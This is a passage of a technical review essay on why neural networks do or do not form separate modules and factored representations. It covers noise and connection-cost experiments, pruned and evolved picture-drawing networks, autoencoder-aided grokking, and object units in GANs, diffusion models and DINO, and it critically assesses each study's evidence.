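for every pair of nonzero weights $w_1$ and $w_2$. The minimums run over the dataset, the angle brackets denote an average, and the sign of each quantity is chosen so that its minimum is no further from zero than its maximum. With both weights equal to 1, the square gives 4 > 2, while the diamond gives 1 on the left and 2 on the right, so the condition fails. One failure is enough to make some mixing worthwhile. The strength of the weight penalty doesn't appear in the condition at all.

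The condition also has a geometric form. The ranges and correlations of the quantities define an ellipse, and the best code is modular exactly when this ellipse fits inside the smallest convex shape that contains all the data. For these two datasets, the ellipse is a circle of radius 1, which fits inside the square but not inside the diamond.

Correlation alone doesn't break the condition. Suppose the two quantities in the square agree 99% of the time. With weights of 1 and −1, the left side is $4 - 1.96 = 2.04$, which is still above 2. As long as every corner occurs, however rarely, the best code keeps the two quantities separate. This conclusion seems too strong to hold in practice, since a handful of rare examples would determine the whole code. Dorrell and colleagues attribute the influence of these examples to requiring perfect recovery. When they allowed some error, the best code ignored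 very rare points.

The researchers found the same pattern in networks that the theorem doesn't cover. In one task, a ReLU network took an image with one lit pixel as input and output the pixel's region and its position within that region. With penalties on activity and weights, the hidden units specialised in one answer or the other. When they removed corner combinations from the data, the units mixed the two answers, but removing combinations along the diagonal did much less harm. Without the constraints, the units didn't specialise even when region and position were independent.

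The theory may also explain why grid cells, which fire at regularly spaced positions as an animal moves, responded only to position in one experiment with rewards but to both position and reward in another. Position and reward were correlated in both experiments, but only the second ruled out some combinations of the two. Dorrell and colleagues reproduced this in simulated networks that moved through rooms. The units stayed specialised as long as some rooms had randomly placed rewards, but came to respond to both position and reward when every room had rewards in the same fixed places.

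In another of their simulations, a network tracked three objects whose positions were correlated, and each unit encoded the position of only one object. An observer who knew about only two of the objects would conclude that the units for the third were mixed, because its position was correlated with theirs. So in a test for modules, a unit can look mixed just because the researcher left out the quantity it represents.

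### Noise that grows with activity

Real neurons are noisy, and their noise tends to increase with their firing rate. *Modular connectivity in neural networks emerges from Poisson noise-motivated regularisation* tested whether such noise leads a network to form separate groups of units for separate jobs. The task had four inputs and four outputs, and each output was a different random function of one input. The network was fully connected, with three hidden layers of 32 units, so nothing in its architecture kept the four functions apart. The inputs and outputs were already separated, though, as they were for the networks that learned two adders. During training, every unit received noise with a variance proportional to $|h|^\alpha$, where $h$ is the unit's activity.

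With $\alpha = 1$ or $\alpha = 2$, the connections formed four clusters, one for each function. No modules formed with $\alpha = 0$, where the noise is additive and its size doesn't depend on the activity. None formed without noise either.

For a network with one hidden layer, the extra error that the noise causes is

$$\Delta L = \sigma^2 \sum_j \|W_j\|^2\, |h_j|^{\alpha}$$

where $\sigma$ sets the strength of the noise and $W_j$ holds the outgoing weights of unit $j$. With $\alpha = 0$, the activity drops out and only the squared weights remain. Additive noise therefore has the same effect as an L2 penalty, which penalises squared weights much as weight decay does. Rotating the code leaves this penalty unchanged, so mixing costs nothing extra.

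For the square dataset, each unit's squared outgoing weights sum to 1 in both codes. With $\sigma = 0.1$, additive noise adds an error of 0.02 to either code. When $\alpha = 2$, the error is 0.01 times the energy in the table, or 0.04 for the separate code and 0.06 for the mixed one. This difference depends on the constants that keep the activity from going negative. Without them, both codes would have an energy of 2. This fits the finding that a linear network without these constants stayed tangled even with $\alpha = 2$.

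Adding the formula to the loss as a penalty also produced modules without any noise, provided the units used an activation function like ReLU. Functions that level off for large inputs, such as tanh, worked much less well. Dropout, which switches off random units during training, produced modules too. Switching off a more active unit causes a bigger disturbance, so dropout acts like noise that grows with activity.

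Modules made the networks more robust to noise. In a network without modules, an output can depend on irrelevant inputs through several routes whose contributions cancel, as they appear to do in the retrained skull network. Noise disrupts this cancellation. Modular networks avoid the problem because they don't have these routes.

The main limitation is that the number of training examples needed for modules to form grew exponentially with the number of separate functions, because the network has to learn from the examples which inputs don't affect each output. More noise strengthened the modules but reduced accuracy. Both results make it doubtful that noise alone could divide a network into modules for a task with hundreds of parts.

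### What ordinary training produces

Research on whether ordinary networks are modular began by examining their wiring. Filan and colleagues studied in 2021 how well feedforward networks divide into clusters of strongly connected neurons, and Hod and colleagues asked in 2022 whether such clusters are more coherent than random sets of neurons. In *Inducing, Detecting and Characterising Neural Modules*, Soligo, Ferraro and Boyle (2025) object that the clustering method in both studies requires specifying the number of clusters in advance and is impractical for large networks. Csordás and colleagues, whose networks learned two adders, had tested for modularity in function rather than wiring.

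More recent studies measure ordinary networks mainly as a baseline for their own methods. In *Sparse Competition during Training For the Emergence of Specialized Modules*, Rossigneux and Haroun (2026) trained an image classifier on 100 kinds of object and divided one hidden layer of 512 neurons into four equal blocks. They measured how much knowing which block responds most strongly tells you about the object's class. An ordinary network scored 0.036 nats (a unit of information) out of a possible 1.39.

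This low score doesn't rule out functional modules, because the researchers chose the blocks by position, and a group of neurons for dogs could be scattered across all four. The same study tested a penalty that concentrates strong weights inside the chosen blocks, and the score rose only to 0.049. This result is more informative because the penalty made the wiring modular, but the blocks still specialised little by class.

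### Function before wiring

Tomoda, Tsuda and Yamaguti (2025), in *Emergence of Functionally Differentiated Structures via Mutual Information Optimization*, tracked how wiring and function developed in recurrent networks. In one task, a network of 40 neurons had to remember two independent on-off signals. The researchers divided the neurons into two halves in advance and penalised the information the halves shared, which a second network estimated throughout training. They then calculated $Q$ separately from the weights between neurons and from the correlations between their activities.

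With the penalty, the score for activity averaged 0.30, compared with about −0.02 without it. The score can be negative because the groups are fixed and may be worse than a random division. The weights had a lower score, 0.11, and separated later and more gradually than activity, which separated within the first 300 of 1,000 training steps.

A second task, separating a mixture of two chaotic signals, gave a clear example of separation in function without separation in structure. Without an L2 penalty on the weights, the activity score was 0.38 but the weight score was only 0.013. Adding the penalty raised the weight score to 0.088 and left the activity score about the same.

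This result is compatible with the noise experiments, where an L2 penalty produced no modules, if the penalty on shared information is what separates the two halves of the network. Once each half works alone, many of the connections between them no longer help with the task, so the L2 penalty can shrink them. Before that, the connections carry useful information, and the L2 penalty is unlikely to shrink them more than other connections.

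Tomoda and his co-workers suggest that functional specialisation probably drives structural change, in brains as well as in artificial networks. Their experiment is weak evidence for this claim. The penalty acted directly on activity and only indirectly on weights, so one would expect activity to separate first. The time course for the memory task also comes only from the 10 of 20 runs in which the wiring became clearly modular. In the failed run that they examined closely, one half handled nearly all of the task while the other produced mostly noise. This also keeps shared information low, and they had not specified that both halves should be useful.

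### Modules in agents and in competing groups

Soligo and her co-workers applied a connection penalty to reinforcement learning, in which a network learns from rewards which actions to take. Their agents searched small grids for a goal or a key, in some cases while avoiding obstacles. The researchers gave every neuron a position and penalised strong connections more if they were long. They also occasionally swapped the positions of neurons when this lowered the penalty.

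The networks split into modules for different directions of movement. Disabling one module in an agent that searched for a key reduced up and down moves by 95%. In an agent trained with a weaker penalty, disabling one module reduced up and down moves by 91%, but disabling the other reduced left and right moves by only 42%. These interventions are much better evidence that the modules do separate jobs than the pictures of the wiring, which look convincingly modular in both agents.

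At the penalty strength where modules first appeared, the agents' average reward fell by about 12% in the two kinds of grid with moving obstacles and by 0.8% in the task with keys. But in the retina experiments, the connection cost improved performance, probably because evolution without it often got stuck before solving the task, while the agents already learned well without a penalty. The agents' networks also ended up with around 90% fewer parameters, or better.

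Soligo and colleagues gave their agents separate coordinate inputs and separate actions for each direction, so the task was already divided, as in the noise experiments. An agent that sees only pixels would first have to work out the coordinates. When the team trained an agent to play Pong, where the paddle moves along one line, it developed a single module.

Rossigneux and Haroun used competition between blocks of neurons instead of a penalty on connections. For each image, the network keeps only the block with the strongest response and sets the rest of the layer to zero. One term added to the loss rewards a clear winner for each image, and another rewards equal use of the blocks across many images. Neither term uses the class labels. The information about class rose from 0.036 to 0.649 nats, while accuracy fell by only about one percentage point. Classes from the same broad category, such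 as dogs or vehicles, shared a block about three times as often as expected by chance.

Their deletion test is less impressive. They assigned each class to the block that won most often for it, deleted one block at a time, and compared the loss of accuracy on that block's own classes with the loss on the others:

| Layer | Ordinary network | Modular wiring | Competing blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second hidden layer | 10.6 points | 21.9 points | 11.0 points |
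| Third hidden layer | 6.8 points | 13.9 points | 18.2 points |

In the second layer, competition barely improved on an ordinary network, and modular wiring did better than both. Rossigneux and Haroun point out that the wiring penalty concentrated most classes in one or two of the four blocks, whereas competition spread them evenly. That is a fair point about balance, but it doesn't explain why competing blocks were no more specialised than arbitrary ones on this measure. Part of the gap probably comes from the test, because each class is assigned to the block that responds to it most strongly. Deleting that block should do extra damage even in a network with no real modules.

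With competition or the penalty on shared information, the researchers chose the groups and rewarded them for behaving differently, so training determined only which group did which job. With a connection cost or noise, training also determined how many groups there were and which neurons belonged to each.

### Whether large models pay for mixing

In most of these experiments, modules appear when using one neuron or connection for several jobs puts the network at a disadvantage. A tangled network needs more generations to adapt to a new goal, or more wiring, or more activity to keep its units from going negative, or it is more affected by noise. The disadvantage also has to depend on individual neurons or connections. An L2 penalty alone doesn't favour separate neurons, because it can stay the same when a code is rotated. Neurons did specialise in networks trained on modular addition with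 weight decay, but they can also do so without it.

Large language models are usually trained with weight decay, but that kind of penalty on weights produced no modules in the noise experiments. Removing connections also brings little benefit on their hardware, because a standard matrix multiplication takes the same time whether a weight is zero or not. Dropout would be a more suitable pressure, but many developers of large language models leave it out. The training data cover many tasks, but these are mixed together throughout training, so the model has to perform all of them at once instead of readapting as it would if the goal kept changing. This is closer to Espinosa-Soto and Wagner's account, in which modules keep new patterns from interfering with old ones, though their evidence comes from gene networks.

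Mixture-of-experts models are the clearest exception because their routing, like competition between blocks, limits how much of the network can process each piece of text. However, several experts can still learn the same thing.

Separate directions are therefore a more reasonable expectation for an ordinary dense model than separate groups of neurons. This prediction comes from small networks, as none of these experiments used a large language model. The penalty for sharing neurons may also be different at a larger scale, where a model with far more features than neurons has to share them regardless.

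## What changes the outcome in picture-drawing networks

The evolved skull network grew step by step from a tiny one as people chose pictures they liked, while its retrained copy started at full size and was trained to match one picture. We can't tell from this comparison alone which of these differences matters. Several experiments, one of them much older than the comparison, change only some of them.

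### Symmetry before detail

According to Sheppard and colleagues, Kumar and colleagues suspected that the winding path of the search explains much of the result. For example, suppose a distant ancestor of the skull draws a symmetric blob by passing the horizontal coordinate through a Gaussian. An eye socket that later builds on this Gaussian appears on both sides. If people keep choosing symmetric pictures, more of the network comes to depend on that early unit, and a mutation that breaks it spoils everything built on it.

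Gradient descent fits the outline, the eyes and the mouth at the same time, so none of them has to build on a symmetric unit that came first.

*On the Deleterious Effects of A Priori Objectives on Evolution and Representation* (Woolley and Stanley, 2011) shows the skull's ancestry over 74 generations, including earlier pictures that resemble a crescent, a doughnut and a dish. Woolley and Stanley argue that early choices such as left-right symmetry can become "founding principles" for later generations. The ancestry fits this account, since doughnuts and dishes are symmetric. But Woolley and Stanley don't trace when symmetry entered the skull's network, and a single ancestry can't show what would have happened if the details had come first.

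### Evolving towards a fixed picture

Woolley and Stanley's main experiment asked whether Picbreeder's own algorithm could find its pictures again when they became targets. They used the same software and the same kinds of mutation, but replaced the human user with a formula. It compared each candidate with the target on the brightness of every pixel and on the change in brightness between neighbouring pixels. They also raised the population from 15 to 150 and allowed 30,000 generations. There were six greyscale targets, with 20 runs for each:

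| Target | Successful runs | Generations: original | Generations: with target (median) | Connections: original | Connections: with target (mean) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 14 | 1 | 965 | 5 | 23.4 |
| Crescent | 11 | 12 | 2,320 | 7 | 26.4 |
| Eye | 1 | 12 | 4,840 | 16 | 24 |
| Warp | 0 | 5 | – | 12 | – |
| Butterfly | 0 | 90 | – | 75 | – |
| Skull | 0 | 74 | – | 57 | – |

The formula itself could guide evolution. When Woolley and Stanley supplied the right wiring for the simplest picture and let evolution adjust only its five weights, 19 of 20 runs succeeded, in a median of 135 generations. Evolution had trouble when it also had to grow the wiring.

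Woolley and Stanley explain the failures by looking at the intermediate pictures. The user who bred the original eye went through about seven generations of pictures that look nothing like an eye. Selecting for resemblance to an eye discards such pictures and favours small local corrections instead. Each correction needs a little extra structure, so the network becomes a patchwork. They therefore argue that a more accurate measure of resemblance would make the problem worse.

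This explains well why the search gets stuck, but the evidence about representation is thinner. Picbreeder's mutations never delete anything, so a network evolved over hundreds of generations will usually be larger than one from the first generation. But size doesn't depend only on the number of generations, since one successful run on the simplest picture ended with 23 connections after 440 generations and another with 20 after 9,320. In the runs Woolley and Stanley display, the networks for the two most complex targets also stayed small. The attempts at the butterfly had 23 to 34 connections, compared with 75 in the original, and the attempts at the skull had 22 to 29, compared with 57. These attempts failed, so their small size isn't evidence of good organisation, but it does show that size is a poor measure of disorder. Woolley and Stanley didn't look at activation maps or sweep weights,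 so a re-evolved crescent with 26 connections could still be perfectly symmetric inside.

The failure to find the skull again is also less surprising than it sounds. Picbreeder's users found one skull among thousands of pictures, without looking for it. If they had started over, they would probably have found other things. Woolley and Stanley similarly say that deliberately breeding the skull from scratch is virtually impossible, even for a person.

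A search with a target can still preserve variety. *In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness* (Earle, Arulkumaran and colleagues, 2026) cites later work in which evolution towards known Picbreeder pictures went better when the algorithm also preserved a range of solutions. So searching too narrowly may do more harm than having a target.

### Replacing the people with models

Earle and colleagues rebuilt Picbreeder and kept its open-ended search, but had vision-language models, which take pictures as well as text, choose the pictures instead of people. These agents breed and branch much as the site's users did, except that each has to publish one picture after 20 generations.

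One of these archives contained a network that draws a skull. Earle and colleagues added values between −1 and 1 to each of its weights in turn, and displayed the weights that changed the picture most. The picture changed fairly smoothly and mostly still looked like a skull, but they found no weight with an effect as clear as opening the mouth or closing one eye. The team's interactive page, *The AI Picbreeder Experiment* (Earle, Arulkumaran and colleagues, 2026), places this network between the other two skull networks, less fractured than the one trained by gradient descent and less cleanly divided than the one people bred.

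Showing the most disruptive weights is a stricter rule than choosing examples by hand, so the smoothness is probably real. Its cause is harder to identify. Earle and colleagues point out that their skull came from NEAT, the algorithm that grows Picbreeder's networks, while the retrained skull came from gradient descent on a network with fixed wiring. They also note that the two images differ. The agents' skull is cruder, so it has less fine detail to spoil and fewer parts to control.

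A network evolved by random selection would be a useful control. Secretan and colleagues showed that picture-drawing networks produce orderly patterns even under random selection, so NEAT and its smooth activation functions might be enough to keep the picture stable regardless of how the networks are selected. Earle and colleagues ran a random baseline to measure the variety of the pictures, but they don't report weight sweeps for it.

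The agents were instructed to evolve images that resemble familiar real-world objects. *The AI Picbreeder Experiment* (2026), a summary by Sakana AI, which employs several of the researchers, stresses that the agents had no target picture and no explicit definition of progress. Their instruction was much looser than a single target, but it gave every agent the same broad aim, which Picbreeder's users didn't have.

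The agents also made smaller leaps between pictures. One human lineage went from a face to an eye to a frog to a car, while an agent lineage that also ended in a car went through an abstract bird, a car seat, a dashboard and a bonnet ornament. If clean controls come from reusing old parts for very different pictures, this might explain why the agents' skull lacked them. That is a guess, but Earle and colleagues already have archives that could be used to test it. They varied the agents' memory, the amount of random choice and the number of distinct personalities, and measured how varied the pictures became. With 1,000 personalities, the archive's range of meanings was slightly wider than the human archive's (0.734 against 0.730), although 10% to 20% of the pictures were noisy patterns. If open-ended search produces well-organised networks, the networks in the more varied archives should respond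 better to weight sweeps. So far there is only one agent-made skull, from a model that mostly produced abstract patterns.

### Keeping the right connections

Do and colleagues still used gradient descent on a fixed picture, but changed the network. They began with the dense version of an evolved network, fixed the weights that were zero or one to preserve the evolved wiring, and gave every other weight a new random value. After training, many hidden units had maps that were roughly symmetric from left to right, though the regularity was only partial and depended on the training settings. Kumar and colleagues had no success when they retrained the skull network on its original wiring, which also suggests that the outcome is fragile.

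Even when this experiment works, it doesn't separate the effect of wiring from the effect of history, because evolution chose the wiring. The wiring alone can produce much of the symmetry. If most of the horizontal information has to pass through a Gaussian before anything else can use it, most units will be nearly symmetric whatever their weights.

Do and colleagues' pruning method is more informative because it starts from a dense network and doesn't copy evolution's wiring. After training, it compares the activation maps of units in the same layer. For two maps $f_k$ and $f_j$, the similarity is the cosine

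$$S_{kj} = \frac{f_k \cdot f_j}{\|f_k\|\,\|f_j\|}$$

The method pairs each unit with the one most similar to it and removes one of the two at random if their similarity is above a threshold. It then continues training the remaining weights without resetting them, and repeats the process. This cut one network from 5,477 weights to 343, still about six times the number of connections in the original skull network. The remaining maps were simpler and more consistently symmetric.

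The threshold for similarity is only one divided by the number of active units in the layer, so in a layer of 20, a cosine of 0.05 is enough. The method therefore removes many units that aren't near-copies, and further training has to make up for their removal.

Removing that many weights isn't enough by itself. Do and colleagues pruned networks to about the same size with three standard methods, Lottery Ticket, Wanda and LLM-Pruner, and found no comparable order. LLM-Pruner also removes whole structures, so the difference doesn't come merely from deleting units instead of single weights. Nothing in the similarity rule rewards symmetry either. For gradient descent on pictures, this comparison is the best evidence that it matters which connections remain.

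Networks trained with the Muon optimiser also reached a lower training loss than those trained with Adam, the usual choice, and after pruning they scored higher on Do and colleagues' measure of organisation. Some of the disorder in pruned networks may therefore arise because the networks weren't trained to a good enough fit.

### A narrow range of depths

Do and colleagues then varied the number of layers by up to three in either direction, using the same pruning each time. For each picture, their score peaked at one depth and fell quickly on both sides. The skull scored highest at 12 layers, and the networks they show with 11 and 13 layers lack the visible order.

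The failure at 13 layers is more interesting than the one at 11, because a 13-layer network can represent everything a 12-layer network can by using the extra layer to pass values along. A good solution exists, but training fails to find it. An 11-layer network may not have room for the evolved solution in its original form. But a change this sharp could also be partly luck. Several runs from different random starts at each depth would show how much of the peak is due to depth and how much to the particular run.

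Do and colleagues also tried to predict the best depth from how poorly a picture compresses as a PNG file, on the theory that more complex pictures need more layers. The best depth roughly tracked compressibility for the three Picbreeder pictures and was more loosely related to it for others. They allow a margin of six layers on either side of the prediction. This narrows the search, but a network can fail when its depth is off by one layer, so the exact depth still has to be found by trial and error.

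### What the compositional score measures

The depth results rely on the compositional score. Each nonzero weight is changed in turn (by 0.5 for the Picbreeder pictures), and a vision-language model judges whether the object survives. Weights with no visible effect also pass, so a network with many useless weights could score high without having any separate parts.

Do and colleagues also give conflicting accounts of the question the model has to answer. In their main text, "yes" means the picture still shows the same object. The prompt in their appendix asks whether the altered picture shows a meaningful change, so "yes" means nearly the opposite. If the program counted "yes" answers to that prompt, the score would reward weights that change the picture. Do and colleagues don't explain the mismatch.

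The three standard pruning methods scored exactly zero on all three pictures. Under the main definition, this would mean that changing any one of a network's weights by 0.5 makes the object unrecognisable, which is hard to believe of networks with hundreds of weights or more. The activation maps do look different, and Do and colleagues say that the scores agree with what they see, but for now the maps are better evidence than the scores.

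### Does width crowd out good solutions?

Do and colleagues offer a theory of why the good range is so narrow. Consider every setting of the weights that draws the picture well, and let $\rho$ be the share of them, by volume, that build it from separate parts. For a picture with $P$ parts and a network with $L$ layers of $W$ units, they derive the bound

$$\rho(W,L) \le \frac{W!}{(W-P)!\;W^{P(L-1)}}$$

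The paper concludes that in wide networks, $\rho$ falls towards zero, so good solutions become too rare to find. It also concludes that in the smallest adequate network, $\rho$ is close to 1, so training can reach almost only good solutions, which it calls "forced uniqueness".

For three parts, the theory puts the ideal network at two layers of six units. With $P=3$ and $L=2$, the bound becomes

$$\frac{W(W-1)(W-2)}{W^3} = \left(1-\frac{1}{W}\right)\left(1-\frac{2}{W}\right)$$

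This bound is 0.56 for six units and 0.76 for twelve, and it approaches 1 as the width grows, so it gives no reason to expect good solutions to become rare in wide two-layer networks. The six-unit figure doesn't support forced uniqueness either, because a share of at most 0.56 can't be close to 1. Do and colleagues list 0.0026 for the six-unit network in their table because their calculation divides by $W^{PL}$ instead of $W^{P(L-1)}$. That value would make forced uniqueness even less likely. With three or more layers, the bound shrinks as the width grows, so the argument about wide networks could still hold there.

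The theory also fits the skull badly. Its ideal depth for $P$ parts is $\log_2(P+1)$, rounded up, so a best depth of 12 would imply at least 2,048 parts and layers of at least 4,096 units. A 12-layer network with 5,477 weights has only about 20 units per layer.

Do and colleagues did find an effect of width in a small experiment. They trained networks to add up three striped patterns, each switched on or off by its own input, with ten random starts for each size. The share of networks whose hidden units specialised in single stripes was highest at a width of six and fell in wider networks. Width therefore affected specialisation in single units, but not necessarily factoring. A wide network could keep the three stripes in separate directions that each involve many units, and this test would not detect that.

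### Several pictures in one network

Kumar and colleagues had suggested training one network on more and more skulls. In a related experiment, Do and colleagues trained a single network on the skull, the butterfly and the apple, with an extra input to select the picture, and pruned it as before. The order they had found with single pictures disappeared.

This is weak evidence against the idea that more pictures will fix the problem, because the three objects have different parts, and networks trained on each picture separately did best at different depths. A network that draws all three can reuse much less across pictures than one that draws eight skulls.

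Pruned networks did better on single pictures from outside Picbreeder. Do and colleagues report symmetric maps and meaningful weight sweeps for images such as a car and a cat. This partly addresses the concern that an orderly solution exists only because evolution produced the target image. The results were only partly orderly for a scene with a red cube and a yellow sphere, and less so for a real butterfly against a varied background.

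### Rewarding activity that compresses

Sheppard and colleagues keep the same network but change the loss. Alongside the picture-drawing network, they train an autoencoder, which they call a "unified factored organizer". This second network compresses its input to a few numbers and learns to rebuild the input from them. In one version, it compresses a single unit's entire activation map from 65,536 values to two, and it also receives a label giving the unit's layer and activation function. In another version, it compresses a whole layer's activity at one pixel to four numbers.

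If $r_k$ is one of these inputs and $\hat r_k$ is the autoencoder's reconstruction, the auxiliary loss is the average squared error over all $K$ inputs, each with $n$ values:

$$L_{\text{aux}} = \frac{1}{Kn}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\|\hat r_k - r_k\|^2$$

The picture-drawing network minimises this together with its ordinary error:

$$L = L_{\text{task}} + \lambda L_{\text{aux}}$$

Sheppard and colleagues rescale each unit's activity to the same mean and spread before passing it to the autoencoder. Otherwise the network could reduce the auxiliary loss by making all its activity tiny. They also keep $\lambda$ at zero for the first 1,000 steps and then raise it gradually, so the network can begin to fit the picture before the auxiliary loss affects training.

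Sheppard and colleagues use an unusual rule to train the autoencoder, updating it only on the values it already reconstructs best. Suppose a map has four pixels and the autoencoder misses them by 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 2. The last pixel accounts for 4 of the 4.14 in total squared error, so an ordinary autoencoder would mostly learn to reproduce that pixel, and the penalty on the picture-drawing network for that pixel would shrink. If the rule selected a quarter of the values, the autoencoder would learn only from the pixel with an error of 0.1, while the picture-drawing network would still have to reduce the error at all four.

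Among networks with the butterfly's dense architecture, all trained for 50,000 steps, those trained with the autoencoder had more symmetric units than those trained without it. Some of their units drew recognisable features of the butterfly. Many units became near-copies of one another when the input was whole maps, and many showed the butterfly's main outline when the input was one pixel at a time.

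The auxiliary loss does not compare left with right, so a lopsided map repeated across many units would compress as well as a symmetric one. The symmetry probably comes from the two losses together. When units must share only a few patterns, and those patterns must add up to a symmetric picture, there is less room for lopsided contributions that cancel each other out.

Symmetric maps appear both when copies are added and when Do and colleagues' method deletes units that resemble one another, so redundancy can't be the main obstacle to symmetry. Both methods leave the network fewer distinct patterns to work with.

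Sheppard and colleagues acknowledge that their results are inconsistent. The quality of the maps depends on the random seed, and poor settings stop the network from fitting the picture. Even the successful networks they display drew the butterfly's small body slightly less well than the ordinary network did. The comparison also relies on how the maps look. Counting symmetric units across many seeds would be more convincing, and weight sweeps would show whether the new symmetry also brings separate controls.

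### Grokking sooner

The numerical evidence for the method comes from experiments on grokking, the delayed generalisation that networks show on modular arithmetic. Sheppard and colleagues trained a two-layer transformer on half of the 9,312 division problems modulo 97 and recorded how many steps it took to reach 99% accuracy on the other half. They ran each method with eight random seeds, and the median with weight decay alone was 98,000 steps.

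They applied the autoencoder either to the activity of ordinary units or to attention weights, which set how much the transformer draws on each position in the problem. Two controls used the same autoencoder without the selective rule. In one, it trained on everything, and in the other, it kept its random starting weights. The table gives median steps, with weight decay in every case:

| What the autoencoder compresses | Selective | Trained on everything | Never trained |
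|---|---|---|---|
| One unit over many problems | 48,000 | 79,000 | 92,000 |
| One attention weight over many problems | 8,000 | 38,000 | 1 run of 8 grokked |
| A layer's units on one problem | 31,000 | 59,000 | 41,000 |
| A layer's attention on one problem | 13,000 | 41,000 | 33,000 |

With the best treatment, networks grokked about 12 times sooner than with weight decay alone, and the selective rule did best in every row. But much of the benefit can come from an autoencoder that was never trained. In the last two rows, the untrained autoencoder beat one trained on everything, and on attention it made grokking three times as fast as weight decay did. It can't have learned what regular activity looks like. Sheppard and colleagues suggest that its narrow bottleneck pushes the transformer to treat all the problems in only a few ways. In those rows, grokking was a further 1.3 to 2.5 times faster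 with the selective rule than with the untrained version.

Without weight decay, an ordinary transformer needed a median of 1,255,000 steps to grok. The fastest treatment needed 11,000, about 114 times fewer, but two of its eight runs never grokked within the limit of four million steps. Compressing a layer's attention on one problem gave a smaller speed-up of 78 times, but all eight runs succeeded. Compressing single units failed in seven of eight runs.

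These speed-ups depend on the baselines. Sheppard and colleagues chose a weight decay that reliably produced grokking at around 100,000 steps. This made the speed-ups easy to measure, but other settings might have led to grokking sooner. They tuned the autoencoders by trial and error and used the same settings for the controls. Counting steps also leaves out the computation needed to train a second network. These issues are unlikely to fully account for a factor of 114, but the exact figures shouldn't be given much weight.

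The division result also does not carry over directly to the butterfly network, which has no new pixels to predict. In the division task, a network that finds the rule can answer new problems, so faster grokking is a practical benefit. Connecting the two results would require showing that a network with tidier maps learns a second butterfly faster, or from fewer examples.

### Causes that still come together

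Sheppard and colleagues' butterfly experiment isolates its cause better than the other picture experiments because only the loss changes, while the architecture and target stay the same. Together with the pruning results, it shows that gradient descent can produce largely symmetric units when the target is one fixed picture. Symmetric units don't require human taste, a growing network or a long line of unrelated ancestors, though all three may help.

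The reason the evolved networks turned out so well is still unclear, because the comparisons change several things at a time:

| Networks | Aim | What selects or adjusts | Does the network grow? | What researchers examined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Picbreeder | None shared | People | Yes | Maps and weight sweeps |
| Earle and colleagues | Familiar objects in general | Vision-language models | Yes | Weight sweeps of one skull |
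| Woolley and Stanley | One picture | A formula for resemblance | Yes | Size |
| Kumar and colleagues' copies | One picture | Gradient descent | No | Maps and weight sweeps |

No two rows differ only in their aim, or only in who or what selects. Some of the missing comparisons would take little work. Woolley and Stanley's method reached the crescent in 11 runs, and sweeping the weights of those networks and of the original would show whether a fixed target damages the organisation of a network grown by evolution.

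The effect of learning order needs to be tested separately. One could train a network by gradient descent on the crescent, doughnut, dish and skull, in that order, starting each stage from the previous stage's weights. A second network would learn the same pictures in a random order, but with the skull still last. If only the network that followed the ancestral order kept its symmetry in the early layers, the order would matter even without people or evolution.

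## Objects, parts and background in image models

The skull, butterfly and apple networks each learned a single picture. A large set of photographs includes apples with and without stems, on tables and on trees, so a network trained on it gets far more evidence about which things vary separately. A clean outline of an object doesn't show whether the network has used this evidence, because the retrained apple network also draws a clean outline of the stem, even though the same units produce the stem and the body. For each result on photographs, it therefore matters whether researchers could only read off an object's location or could also change the object without changing the rest of the picture.

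### Switching trees and doors on and off

*GAN Dissection* (Bau, Zhu and colleagues, 2018) studied generative adversarial networks (GANs). In a GAN, a generator turns random numbers into pictures, and a second network learns to tell these pictures from real photographs. The generator learns to make pictures that the second network mistakes for photographs. Each generator in the study learned from photographs of one kind of scene, such as churches or conference rooms, without labels for the objects in them.

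The researchers used labels only afterwards. A separate segmentation model marked the pixels of the generated pictures as table, tree, sky and so on. For each unit, the researchers enlarged its activity to the size of the picture, kept the area above a threshold and compared this area $A$ with the area $B$ of each kind of object:

$$\text{IoU} = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

This score is the intersection over union (IoU). If the unit's area and the tables each cover 100 pixels and share 50 of them, the IoU is 50/150, or 0.33. One unit in a dining-room generator scored 0.34 for tables that varied in colour, material and viewpoint. Units that matched objects were most common in the middle layers, but many units there had no obvious meaning. When people described the 512 units in one layer of a living-room generator, at least half of the people agreed on a word for only 201 units.

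To find out what the units do, Bau and colleagues forced sets of 20 units to zero. In conference rooms, this removed most of the people, curtains or windows, depending on the set. Tables and chairs became smaller or sparser but rarely disappeared. Bau and colleagues suggest that the generator had not learned to produce conference rooms without them, since nearly every conference room has chairs. A follow-up, *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (2020), reports that when tree units were removed from church scenes, the generator left the buildings unchanged and filled in the walls and windows behind the trees. Trees therefore come close to passing the deletion test for a module, although the generator was trained without labels for trees.

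Doors depended more on their surroundings. Activating the same 20 door units produced doors that matched the building in size, material and style, but it produced no doors in the sky or on trees. The units influence whether a door appears, but later layers and the surrounding activity also affect the result.

The evidence about parts is weaker. Bau and colleagues found separate units for a person's head and body, but only by measuring how much each unit's activation overlapped with those parts of the image. In the conference rooms they removed whole people, which doesn't show whether the head could change without the body.

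### Layout in diffusion models

Diffusion models generate a picture by starting from noise and removing it over many steps, so the effect of an intervention can depend on when it happens. *Emergence and Evolution of Interpretable Concepts in Diffusion Models* (2025) used sparse autoencoders to find directions for objects and then strengthened them in chosen regions. This changed the layout when done early in generation, but by the halfway point it no longer moved the main objects. For example, an attempt to move a large book to the top left instead turned a teacup there into a book. Other interventions at this stage changed the style, such as by adding a sandy texture, while the objects stayed in place.

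The interventions changed the image, which is evidence of control, but the control is imperfect because some of the midway edits also distorted the image. Since an edit's effect depends on the step at which it is made, a failed edit at one step doesn't prove that the model has no separate control for layout.

### Outlines in attention maps

A vision transformer keeps a list of numbers for each patch of an image. It keeps another list, the summary token, for the whole image, which draws on the patches through attention. *Emerging Properties in Self-Supervised Vision Transformers* (2021) introduced DINO, a method for training these networks without labels. A student network and a teacher network receive different crops of the same photograph, and the student learns to match the teacher's output. The teacher is a running average of earlier versions of the student.

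After training, the summary token's attention in the last layer often outlined the foreground objects. To measure this, the researchers kept the patches that together received 60% of the attention and compared them with the true object masks in a standard set of photographs, using the best attention head for each model. The average intersection over union (IoU) was 45.9% for DINO, 27.3% for the same architecture trained with labels, and 22.0% for random weights. Random weights score above zero presumably because any mask covering much of a picture will overlap a large object.

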